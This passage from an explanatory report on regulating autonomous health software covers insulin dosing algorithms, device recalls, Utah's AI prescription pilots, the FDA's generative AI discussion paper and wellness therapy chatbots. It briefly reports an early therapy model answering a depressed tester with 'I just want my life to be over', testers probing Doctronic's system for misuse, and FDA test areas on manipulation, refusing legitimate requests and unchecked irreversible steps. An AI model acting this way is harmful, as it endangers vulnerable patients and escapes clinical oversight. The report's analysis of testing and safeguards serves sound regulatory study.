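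The software can handle the most alarming reading in the table, 64 on day 5, on its own by telling Martin to eat something sweet and lowering his dose. The call becomes necessary on day 14, at an unremarkable reading of 144. By then Martin has had a low reading at 40 units and is back at 40 units with glucose still above target, so another increase may be the wrong treatment. He might be snacking late at night, or he might need a different drug or insulin at mealtimes, and the rule cannot distinguish these possibilities. The 2026 review *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem* mentions irregular late eating as a problem for current titration algorithms, which are mostly simple and not personalised.

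A data error could undo this. If the software had recorded Martin's 64 as 164, it would have left him on 40 units that evening instead of cutting to 36, and with a similar reading the next morning the rule would have called for 42. The cap would have blocked the increase and brought in the doctor, though for the wrong reason. For a patient on 20 units, far below the cap, nothing would have blocked an increase. A sensible control is to have the patient confirm each number the software records, or to take readings directly from the meter.

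### Automated insulin delivery

In Martin's case a person still gives the injection and can refuse a dose that looks wrong. Automated insulin delivery removes that step. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm sets the dose, and a pump delivers it. These systems were first established for type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin. Adults with type 2 diabetes can now use them too, and the American Diabetes Association's 2026 *Standards of Care in Diabetes* also recommends them over multiple daily injections for this group (Low Wang, 2026).

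Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump that sticks to the skin. Every five minutes, its algorithm uses the latest sensor readings to predict glucose over the next hour, according to the review *Closed-loop therapy*. Based on that prediction, the pump delivers a tiny dose or none. That makes 288 decisions a day, too many for anyone to approve individually. Instead, the clinician and patient choose a glucose target between 110 and 150 mg/dL, which can vary by time of day, according to *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*. The user can also switch on a setting that restricts insulin during exercise or at other times when hypoglycaemia is more likely.

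The prediction matters because insulin keeps working after the pump delivers it. If glucose is 120 but falling quickly, a system that waited for a low reading would act too late. Automated systems reduce or suspend delivery when they predict glucose will fall too far, and resume as it recovers. They also limit how much insulin the algorithm can give without the user's involvement. Glucose from food can rise faster than insulin starts to work, so users of most systems still have to announce meals, which is why these systems are called hybrid. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial of a system that needs no meal announcements, but the trial involved only six people for a week each.

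If the sensor stops sending readings, the algorithm can't make its predictions, so the system needs a fallback mode that is safe enough without them. Usually the pump keeps giving a modest background dose, and the user takes over the rest. This is safer than guessing, but the user loses the automatic protection of the closed loop. In March 2026 the pump maker Beta Bionics had to correct software that could delay readings from a Dexcom sensor and then switch the pump to dosing without the sensor. The FDA said the pump would then give only background insulin and the meal doses that users requested. It would not correct high glucose or suspend delivery for low glucose unless the user entered a reading by hand.

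In 2023 the FDA issued guidance on closed loops like these, which it calls physiologic closed-loop control. It advises makers to plan for lost or misleading sensor signals, design fallback modes, and test whether users understand what the device is doing and can take over. It also warns that people may come to rely too much on automation. That risk complicates any plan that treats the patient as the backup, because a patient whose pump has worked well for a year has had little practice adjusting treatment without it.

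The evidence that closed loops work is much stronger than the evidence for conversational titration. In one randomised trial in adults, Omnipod 5 users spent 61% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 44% in the control group. *Closed-loop therapy* also reports on a year of everyday use by almost 48,000 adults, who spent 66% of the time in range and 0.9% below it.

The evidence is weaker for type 2 diabetes. The FDA extended its clearance of SmartAdjust, the Omnipod 5 algorithm, to adults with type 2 diabetes based on a study in which 289 people used it for 13 weeks. Their glucose control improved from before the study in all demographic groups, and SmartAdjust caused no serious adverse events. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention participants received. Even so, a study of 289 people using the actual product is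 considerably more evidence than UpDoc had.

### When the reading is wrong

Dose limits don't protect a patient from a sensor that gives a believable but false reading. In November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could give falsely low glucose readings. Users might respond by eating too much carbohydrate or by skipping or delaying insulin. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA gave the recall its most serious classification.

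The FDA describes harm from decisions that patients made themselves, and gives no separate figure for people whose sensors controlled a pump. But an automated system would probably make the same mistake. If the sensor shows 75 when the true value is 240, the algorithm cuts insulin, as its safety rules require. A maximum dose doesn't help when the error leads to too little insulin. Abbott's letter left the final check to patients, telling them to take a second measurement with a blood glucose meter, or the one built into the Libre 3 reader, whenever the sensor's readings didn't match their symptoms or expectations.

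The pump can fail while the sensor works correctly. In 2026 Insulet recalled some Omnipod pods that could deliver less insulin than intended. Glucose would rise, and giving more insulin might not lower it as expected. The system might then warn that it had reached a limit on automated delivery, but the fault could also occur without an alarm. Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by April 17, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*.

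As these recalls show, a plan for automatic adjustment has to include dose limits and ways to detect bad measurements and failed delivery. The recalls don't show that closed loops are more dangerous than injections, since people who inject insulin also make mistakes.

### Whether therapy can have such a plan

Insulin has advantages that most treatments lack. Glucose can be measured and responds to the drug within hours, and clinicians broadly agree on which values are dangerous. When a dose is too high, the known remedy is to eat sugar and take less next time.

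Psychotherapy has no measure that reflects change as quickly as a glucose reading. A patient's score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, can't show whether Sunday's session made her worse by Monday. Behavioural activation also has no agreed maximum dose. A program could stay within every numerical limit in its plan and still harm a patient by responding badly when she mentions a bereavement.

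UpDoc also uses conversation differently from LLM therapy. In UpDoc, conversation is a way to enter data, and the company can keep it separate from the calculation that affects the patient's body. Steptoe concluded that UpDoc's language model got through the FDA because the company kept it "away from the decisions", and expected later companies to give their models a little more of the decision each time. A therapy chatbot couldn't start with that separation, because the conversation is the treatment and every reply is a small treatment decision.

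A defender of clinician-set plans can reply that a protocol can restrict what a therapy program offers without calculating the ideal next step. Suppose a psychologist has examined Ruth, ruled out a thyroid problem, and allowed the app to use written exercises and behavioural activation but not to explore traumatic memories. The app may change exercises once a fortnight and must return to the previous step if her score gets worse. It must contact the psychologist if her score reaches 20, if she misses two questionnaires in a row, or if she gives any answer other than "not at all" to the question about death or self-harm. For adolescents, Liran's proposed limit of perhaps 20 minutes a day would be a kind of dose cap.

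Such a plan would prevent some of the harms in the earlier hazard table, especially a slow worsening that never triggers a response. It also fits the advisory committee's suggestion that the diagnosing clinician could set up the program. But its numbers would be much less certain than Martin's cap of 0.5 units per kilogram, which rests on long experience with insulin. A limit of 20 minutes or a threshold of 20 points would largely be a clinician's judgement. Several of the stopping rules also depend on Ruth answering honestly, so a patient who hides suicidal thoughts from a questionnaire would not trigger them.

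How much the plan can control also depends on how the app produces its text. If the app chooses from exercises that the psychologist has read, the plan covers nearly everything Ruth will see. If an LLM writes the session, the plan can fix the topic and length, and a second program can screen the replies, but nobody has approved the sentences Ruth reads. The case for allowing adjustment within a plan is therefore fairly strong for a scripted therapy app with a clinician who responds to its alerts. It is weaker for a chatbot that writes its own replies, even if a psychologist has chosen the target and signed the plan.

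## The view that software can earn independence in stages

A clinician who signs a treatment plan for Martin or Ruth stays in charge of it until the treatment ends. People who hold the third view think this supervision can be temporary. They would treat software roughly as medicine treats a new doctor, who passes exams, sees patients while a senior colleague checks the decisions, and works alone once the record is good enough. Software would first take tests, and then a clinician would approve each of its decisions, later review them after the fact, and finally check only a sample.

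On this view, software's independence depends on its measured performance, so someone has to decide what to measure and how many patients are enough. Utah is already trying this approach with prescriptions, and in August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a software testing method that borrows from medical training.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can sign agreements that adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only jointly with the agency that regulates the field. For prescriptions, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing, which agrees not to take action against a company whose software does something that normally requires a medical licence.

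The first such agreement covers Doctronic, a company with a health chatbot and a network of doctors who see patients by video. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The software may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions written by a licensed professional. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

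The list of eligible drugs has 192 entries, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. They include vitamins, allergy tablets and treatments for high blood pressure, depression and diabetes, though not insulin. A few, such as the blood thinner apixaban and the heart rhythm drug flecainide, can do serious damage if the patient's condition has changed.

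A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national prescription database and sends the case to a doctor if a more recent prescription has a different dose or schedule. It then asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and any blood tests that were due. Cases that are complicated, contradictory or outside the guidelines go to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

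Doctors approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after it is made, and from then on they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what the company must measure at each stage, such as how often the software and the doctors agree, but it sets no minimum scores and no error rate that would return the software to full review. The state can end the agreement at any time. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) instead repeated a Politico report that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test.

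After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. When Doctronic's software and its doctors disagreed, the company rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state had no robust evidence of benefit yet, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Results for the first five months, published in May, suggested that the software mostly agreed with doctors, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors did the grading. The state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

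In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the program's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill is a chance to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on an outdated or ineffective treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that patients must still see a doctor at regular intervals.

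The reply answers the complaint about the first stage, but the board's argument about reassessment applies mainly to the later stages. The strength of that argument depends on how clinicians handle ordinary refills. Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the software's questions about side effects may be an improvement, though it relies heavily on what the patient remembers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record from an in-person provider.

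The software has a harder job in the second pilot, where Nolla Health's AI can issue a first prescription for acne and so must diagnose the patient's skin condition as well as choose a treatment. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months from the day the service opens and states that Utah is not endorsing the product. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported that some patients were already receiving prescriptions.

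Neither pilot tests the independence Ruth's app would need. Doctronic's software can continue a treatment or call a doctor, but it can't adjust anything, which is partly why the board fears patients will stay on the wrong dose. Nolla's software chooses a treatment, but for a condition where a poor choice usually means irritated skin or a few wasted weeks.

### What a clean record proves

Even if the doctors find no serious errors in Nolla's first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be well above zero. A system that makes a serious error in 2% of cases has about a 13% chance of making none in 100 cases.

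Statisticians turn this reasoning into an upper limit on the serious error rate. If the software makes a serious error with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. When *n* is large, that value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three.

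| Point reached with no serious errors | Cases | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla: doctors stop approving in advance | 100 | 3% |
| Doctronic: doctors stop approving in advance | 250 | 1.2% |
| Nolla: doctors stop reviewing every case | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic: doctors stop reviewing every case | 1,250 | 0.24% |
| Enough to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.01% |

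A single serious error in 500 cases raises the limit to nearly 1%. Whether 0.6% is good enough depends on how much harm the error does. Across 100,000 acne patients, it would mean up to 600 bad prescriptions, most of which would probably do little lasting harm. The same rate would be alarming for a blood thinner.

The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every error and that later patients resemble earlier ones. If reviewers catch only half the errors, the limit doubles, to 1.2% after 500 cases. As for resemblance, if Doctronic's first 1,250 patients were spread evenly over the 192 drugs, each drug would have six or seven patients. In practice, common drugs will account for most patients, and some rarer ones may have one patient or none. Politico's version of the first stage, with 250 reviews per class, would solve part of this problem.

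Spot checks add to the record slowly. If Doctronic handled 2,000 renewals a month and doctors reviewed 10% of them, it would take about 12 more years to reach 30,000 reviewed cases. Reports from patients and pharmacists would help, but only with harms that someone notices and connects to the renewal.

The numbers are worse for Ruth's app because the error that matters most can occur only in a small share of sessions. If one session in 200 contained a veiled reference to suicide, 500 reviewed sessions would include two or three. If there were three and the app caught them all, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would still be 63%. Reviewing sessions this way would not give a good estimate in any feasible period of supervision, so anyone who wants software to earn independence in mental health has to test rare dangers with simulated cases before and during the supervised stages.

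### The FDA's grid

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that combines such tests with clinical evaluation. According to the agency's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper isn't guidance, even in draft, and doesn't change policy or specify what evidence makers should submit.

The paper starts with a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it gives information, such as a heart disease risk score, without recommending anything. At the second level, it directs someone towards an action, for example by urging a patient to go to an emergency department. At the third, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest, it acts fully autonomously. The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

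The FDA's examples, as reported by Innolitics, show why it wants both axes, because autonomy alone doesn't determine a product's risk. Among software that only supplies information, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain or about adjusting basal insulin ranks high. Among software that acts autonomously, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below starting the orders, after a stroke, for a clot-dissolving drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

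Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the same output may rank higher if it goes to a patient, because a patient may be less able to tell whether it is reliable. A psychologist who reads that Ruth should stop her written exercises can compare the advice with other patients' experience, but Ruth can't. The FDA raises a similar question about generalists who use software meant for specialists. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the agency is also considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes patient-facing information any less directive. Innolitics reads the FDA's paper as saying that it doesn't.

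Conversations are hard to place on the grid because they can move from one part of it to another. A chat that begins with general facts about low mood may end, twenty messages later, with a recommendation to stop seeing a therapist. The FDA therefore wants to assess the whole course a realistic conversation might take.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison partly holds, because a wrong output is more likely to reach the patient when there is less supervision. But the grid doesn't show how often the software is wrong, so a fixed insulin rule and a chatbot that improvises doses could fall in the same square. The second part of the FDA's paper is meant to address this gap.

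### Ten areas of testing and five kinds of clinical evidence

The FDA calls this part a competency-based approach. No one tests medical students on every case they might see, and the agency thinks it may be just as unreasonable to test an LLM on every possible input, Digital Health Insights reported. Examiners would instead test a range of abilities. They would use the finished product as patients will use it, because instructions, safety filters and screen design can change how the underlying model behaves.

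Makers would first benchmark the software by running large sets of prepared cases through it, without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten areas, and a maker would choose among them based on the product's use and risk.

| Group | Area | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Slow or missing escalation, needless escalation, false reassurance |
| Safety | Staying within its role | Giving way to manipulation, drifting off task, refusing legitimate requests |
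| Safety | Knowing its limits | False confidence when evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical skill | Knowledge | Errors about guidelines, drug interactions or special groups of patients |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical skill | Handling numbers | Wrong doses or units, failure to question an implausible reading |
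| Clinical skill | Communication | Confusing or coercive language, encouraging too much reliance |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Different answers to the same question reworded or asked again |
| Generalisability | Groups of patients | Worse results for some dialects, accents or levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Acting in several steps | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps with no human check |

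The last area applies only to software that plans and carries out tasks by itself. Several of the others match problems in earlier examples. A test of numbers could include a patient whose reading jumps from 64 to 164 between messages, and a test of information gathering could include a user with Ruth's symptoms and an underactive thyroid. Benchmarks can also test rare events. A maker can write a thousand veiled references to suicide, whereas it might take years for them to come up in a supervised pilot. But invented messages may be easier to recognise than real ones, so a high score only roughly predicts how the software will perform with patients.

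For that reason the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five forms, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. The maker runs the software on records of real patients from the past.
2. The software works alongside ordinary care, but nobody acts on its output. The FDA calls this shadow deployment.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge how the software handled real cases.
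5. The maker runs a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

Not every product would need the fifth stage. The first two suit prescription renewals, where the software's decision can be compared with a doctor's decision on the same request. They suit therapy less well, because what Ruth types next depends on what the app has just asked. An old transcript records a patient's answers to a human therapist's questions, which differ from those the software would have asked. A therapy chatbot probably needs testing with actors or in a prospective study to produce useful evidence.

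The right comparison for this software is also unsettled. For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing it with a panel of qualified clinicians or a typical clinician in practice. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the agency also asks whether it should sometimes compare a product with the care a patient would otherwise get, which might be a delayed appointment or nothing. As Trister told the FDA's advisers, a product can meet that last standard much more easily.

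Another suggestion in the paper is that the agency might accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

### Licences for software and levels of autonomy

Several academics want to take the comparison with doctors further and have clinical AI licensed. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper cites work by Patel and Blumenthal, by Freyer and colleagues, and by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, who set out a licensing framework.

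Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes one such framework in *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* Software would pass the equivalent of national board exams and then go through a supervised pilot. Selected health systems with AI expertise would introduce it into practice. State medical boards could handle continuing oversight and discipline, while a federal body kept their standards consistent so that a company wouldn't have to apply to 50 states. Another proposal, reported by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), would give the power to certify and decertify clinical AI either to the FDA or to a new national board run jointly by government and private organisations.

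A licence differs from an ordinary device authorisation mainly in that the licensing body can later require periodic re-examination, restrict the holder to certain work, or suspend the licence. Rittenberg (2025), in an editorial in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, considered this more flexible than current regulation but wondered whether anyone could assemble the expertise to license AI. Utah's board is a mild warning because its members, who have decades of medical experience, first learned about the state's AI pilot after it had started.

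More fundamentally, the analogy is weak because passing an exam shows less about software than about a doctor. Exams work for doctors partly because someone who can answer hard questions about kidney disease almost certainly also knows that a patient who stops replying may be in trouble. Software can answer those questions and still miss that warning sign. A software error can also harm more patients than a poor doctor in one practice, because every copy of the program has the same fault. These are reasons to require broader exams and larger samples than medicine demands of people, but they don't rule out a staged licence.

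Other writers borrow from the levels used to classify self-driving cars. SAE International, an engineering body, numbers these levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within defined conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop. At Level 5, it can drive itself anywhere.

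The most useful lesson for health software comes from Level 3 cars, which require a human who is ready and able to take over. If Ruth is the only human available, her illness may leave her unable to take over when it matters most. An app without a clinician therefore has to work more like a Level 4 car, with strict limits on where it operates. Doctronic's drug list and exclusions are limits of this kind. But medicine often has no equivalent of pulling over. UpDoc's software locks when a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, but that patient still needs insulin the same evening. Developers would have to show separately that their software is safe when it stops, with evidence that patients who reach the limit get care.

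### Objections and the question of legal authority

The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, and they conflict, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Business groups broadly like the direction. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) called the two-axis structure "a meaningful conceptual advance", but asked the agency to refine it and to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Innolitics, which sells testing and regulatory services to device makers, also welcomed the paper. Provider groups want device makers to be responsible for how the devices perform, according to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026).

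Lawyers and regulatory specialists have found gaps. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grid doesn't show which functions are devices, how much evidence each region would require, or how it relates to Classes I, II and III, so a company could place its product correctly and still not know what to do next. Lenz notes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for checks that device makers already perform. She is more concerned that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how to define good performance for software whose outputs vary, because pass marks have to come from that definition. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has the same gap, since it lists measures without pass marks.

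It is also unclear whether the FDA could put all this into practice. The agency regulates products, while states license the people who practise medicine, and software that does a doctor's work falls between the two. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over such devices and expect confusion among regulators. The FDA left open whether it would need new powers. Lenz thinks testing before release fits existing law but some later controls may not.

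States can waive their own licensing rules but not federal law. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, for example, leaves the company to obtain whatever federal permissions it needs. A full system of staged independence would probably need both levels of government, and it may take a while. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later.

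### An FDA pilot that lets patients in first

An FDA pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), announced on December 8, 2025, already gives some products access to patients before the agency has authorised them. Participating makers can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale and the rules on investigational devices, according to Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025). The pilot is linked to Medicare's ACCESS program, which ties payment for technology-supported care of chronic disease to patients' results.

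The trade publication Medical Device Network reported that the FDA was looking for around ten manufacturers with devices for heart and metabolic conditions, muscle and joint problems, or behavioural health. The devices can include generative AI products. MedTech Dive gives the example of a voice-based therapy product from Limbic.

Like Utah's pilots, TEMPO is small and temporary, but it relaxes a different control. In Utah, the software reaches patients at once, and a doctor approves its decisions until it has a track record. TEMPO gives the maker relief from review before sale, and the terms described in the announcement don't include a fixed number of cases after which supervision changes. The relief can also extend to 21 CFR Part 50, the federal regulations on informed consent in research. Informed consent is the protection patients would most need if they are helping to establish whether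 a therapy product works, so a supporter of earned independence has reason to want it kept until the product has a track record.

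## The view that people should get such software without a prescription

TEMPO gives early access only to a few makers that the FDA selects. People who hold the fourth view want anyone to be able to get health software directly, as they would buy a painkiller or a blood pressure monitor. Their first argument is that care is scarce. In a 2026 presentation for the Society for Digital Mental Health, Coder cited OECD figures showing that 60% of people who need mental health care can't get it, compared with 3.8% for general medical care. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.8 million people are on UK National Health Service (NHS) waiting lists for mental health care.

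About 3 in 10 young American adults already use AI chatbots or apps for mental health support, according to a March 2026 poll cited in Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*. The Oxford Internet Institute found that 31% of regular chatbot users in the UK turn to them for personal and emotional support. That figure includes people who only want help with a decision, so it doesn't measure how many use a chatbot in place of treatment.

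Supporters therefore compare an app like Ruth's with a general chatbot as well as with no care. Caitlin Stamatis, head of research at Slingshot AI, describes the alternative as "ChatGPT – or nothing". Slingshot makes Ash, a chatbot it calls purpose-built, by which it means that developers trained the model on mental health data, added safeguards for crises, and rewarded it for good health outcomes as well as, or instead of, user engagement.

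The argument works only if the purpose-built tool is safer than ChatGPT, and building a model for therapy doesn't guarantee that. Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth trained its first therapy model on mental health forums. When a tester wrote about feeling depressed, its reply included "I just want my life to be over". A second model, trained on transcripts of psychotherapy, gave clinically appropriate answers only about one time in ten. The team then wrote its own training dialogues, which led to Therabot.

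### Two versions of the case

Derrick Hull, a psychologist who leads research and development at Slingshot, argued for a simpler version of this view before the FDA's advisers in November 2025. Hull said that Ash helps with everyday stress and relationship problems, and that existing rules already cover the main risks of such a product. Hull said the maker should label it clearly, remind users that it can't diagnose or treat them, and show them where to find human help in a crisis. According to the FDA's transcript, Hull asked the committee to make clear that generative AI wellness products can be low risk, and warned against special rules for them. Hull added that the FDA had relaxed its requirements for low-risk mental health tools during the COVID-19 pandemic without any major adverse events. But most of that experience predates chatbots built on LLMs.

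Jacobson wants the FDA to keep reviewing this software but to change what it reviews. A prescription requirement shuts out people who can't find a clinician. Approving software for one diagnosis at a time poorly suits patients whose problems reinforce each other, such as someone who drinks too much because of social anxiety. A model may also be obsolete by the time the agency finishes reviewing it.

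Jacobson therefore suggested that the FDA review how a developer works rather than each product it makes. Developers would need expert-reviewed training data, deliberate attempts to make the model fail, crisis pathways, human oversight, audits, and controls on updates. The FDA tried something similar in its Pre-Cert pilot, which assessed software companies more than individual products. The pilot ended in 2022, and the agency concluded that it would need new legislation to run such a scheme.

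Jacobson also warned that the current rules reward vagueness, because a developer who openly sets out to treat depression faces close scrutiny while most of the market provides similar support without any.

### The edge of the wellness category

The FDA's wellness policy allows makers to be quite vague. A wellness product may mention a disease only by saying that healthy choices "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it, and only if experts generally accept that lifestyle matters for that disease. The FDA's January 2026 guidance gives no example of such a claim for depression.

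The product must also be low risk, which under the guidance means it doesn't pierce the skin, isn't implanted, and doesn't use a technology, such as lasers or radiation, that could hurt people without specific regulatory controls. Sunlamps fail this test, but it's hard to apply to conversation. The agency also tells makers to consider whether it actively regulates products of the same type. It regulates prescription therapy programs for depression, so a therapy chatbot might not count as low risk.

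However, Congress's exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software contains no separate test of risk, so a chatbot actually meant only for stress relief would not face these questions. The maker's description of the product matters here, and Slingshot's description of Ash changed within months. HLTH's *Slingshot AI Launches Ash* (2025) reported in July that Ash was the first AI "designed specifically for therapy". By November, Hull was presenting it as a wellness product.

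If Ruth had downloaded a stress app in the spring and become depressed while using it, the app's legal status wouldn't have changed, because the policy depends on what the maker intends, not on whether the user is ill. The maker could add a notice suggesting that she see a professional, within the limits described earlier, but the policy doesn't require it to.

Some makers do more. Ash has a separate program that checks users' messages for signs of suicide or self-harm, according to *Beyond Simulations* (2026). If it confirms a risk of suicide, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person. It also monitors the model's replies more closely for five turns or until the session ends, whichever comes first. Earkick, another wellness chatbot, has a "panic button" for calling a trusted person and nudges users towards a therapist if they get worse. Its chief executive,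 Karin Andrea Stephan, told Fortune (2025) that the app was never designed to prevent suicide and that nobody would call the police if a user mentioned self-harm.

Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research objects to the category on the grounds that poor coping skills, though a wellness problem, can unpredictably turn into a need for professional help, especially in adolescents. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist on the committee, also found the boundary between wellness and treatment unclear. According to Craven (2025) in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, she thought the FDA's hypothetical over-the-counter treatment sounded more like a wellness app and said the agency would have to define therapy before it could regulate it.

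### What happened to Ash and Woebot

The wellness label has protected Ash only in some places. Slingshot blocked the app in Illinois after the state restricted AI therapy, and people who download it there see a message urging them to email their legislators. In January 2026 the company withdrew Ash from the UK. Its chief executive told users that there was no clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products and that Slingshot couldn't "operate with confidence" without one.

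That explanation suggests the law was ambiguous, but Aguilar (2026) reported in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?* that the UK leaves little room for products to avoid device rules by claiming a wellness purpose. If so, the rules may have been fairly clear but unfavourable to Ash. EU law, by contrast, states that software for lifestyle and wellbeing purposes is not a medical device.

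Woebot was a mostly scripted chatbot that taught cognitive behavioural techniques from 2017, and anyone could use it without a prescription. Its maker tried to satisfy the FDA, and in 2021 it won the agency's breakthrough designation, which speeds up work on promising devices, for a postpartum depression treatment. The company closed the app on June 30, 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

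Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. She also said the agency had given no guidance on how to test products based on LLMs, which the company wanted to add. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reported that a team of nine was working on a new product that would avoid the FDA. This is a founder's account, and it doesn't show whether Woebot could have made enough money under lighter rules. Still, it fits Jacobson's warning, because a company that sought authorisation gave up and chose to avoid the agency for its next product.

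### Proving that people can choose for themselves

To sell Ruth's app without a prescription as a treatment for depression, its maker would have to show that users can do part of a prescriber's job. Users must recognise whether the app suits them, understand the label, use the app correctly, and stop when they should. Makers of over-the-counter drugs test these abilities in three kinds of study. A software maker could adapt these studies and combine them with the usability tests that are standard for devices.

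| Study | What participants do | Example for a depression app |
|---|---|---|
| Label comprehension | Read the label and answer questions about invented people | "Sam's score is 17. Is this app suitable for Sam?" |
| Self-selection | Read the label and decide whether the product is right for them; researchers check the decision against their medical history or a clinician's assessment | Ruth, who scores 14, decides whether to use an app meant for scores below 10 |
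| Actual use | Use the product at home with little help from researchers | Ruth's score rises, and researchers see whether she stops and seeks care |

Researchers running a comprehension study recruit some people who read poorly, and usually set a target for each important message in advance. Suppose the target for self-selection is that at least 90% of people correctly decide whether the app is suitable for them. If 190 of 200 volunteers do, the app passes, because the result is 95% with a lower confidence limit of about 91%. But the result would be the same if the ten who chose wrongly were all the severely depressed people in the study, and all of them had chosen to use the app. For the study to be useful, researchers therefore have to recruit many people who shouldn't use the app, and report their results separately. The FDA has repeatedly refused over-the-counter sale of the cholesterol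 drug lovastatin, partly because too many people in such studies chose it when they shouldn't have.

It is harder to test whether people will stop as instructed. If 300 people used the app at home and 5% became seriously worse, only 15 would have to decide whether to stop. Even if all 15 did, the true share of people who wouldn't stop could be as high as 18%.

Unlike high cholesterol, depression can impair the judgement that the study is testing. Someone who feels hopeless may read "see a doctor if you get worse" and conclude that no doctor could help. People in a manic episode may feel too well to think the warnings apply to them. Study volunteers are also likely to be functioning better than some of the eventual buyers. Even a person who understands the label at first may be unable to act on it months later.

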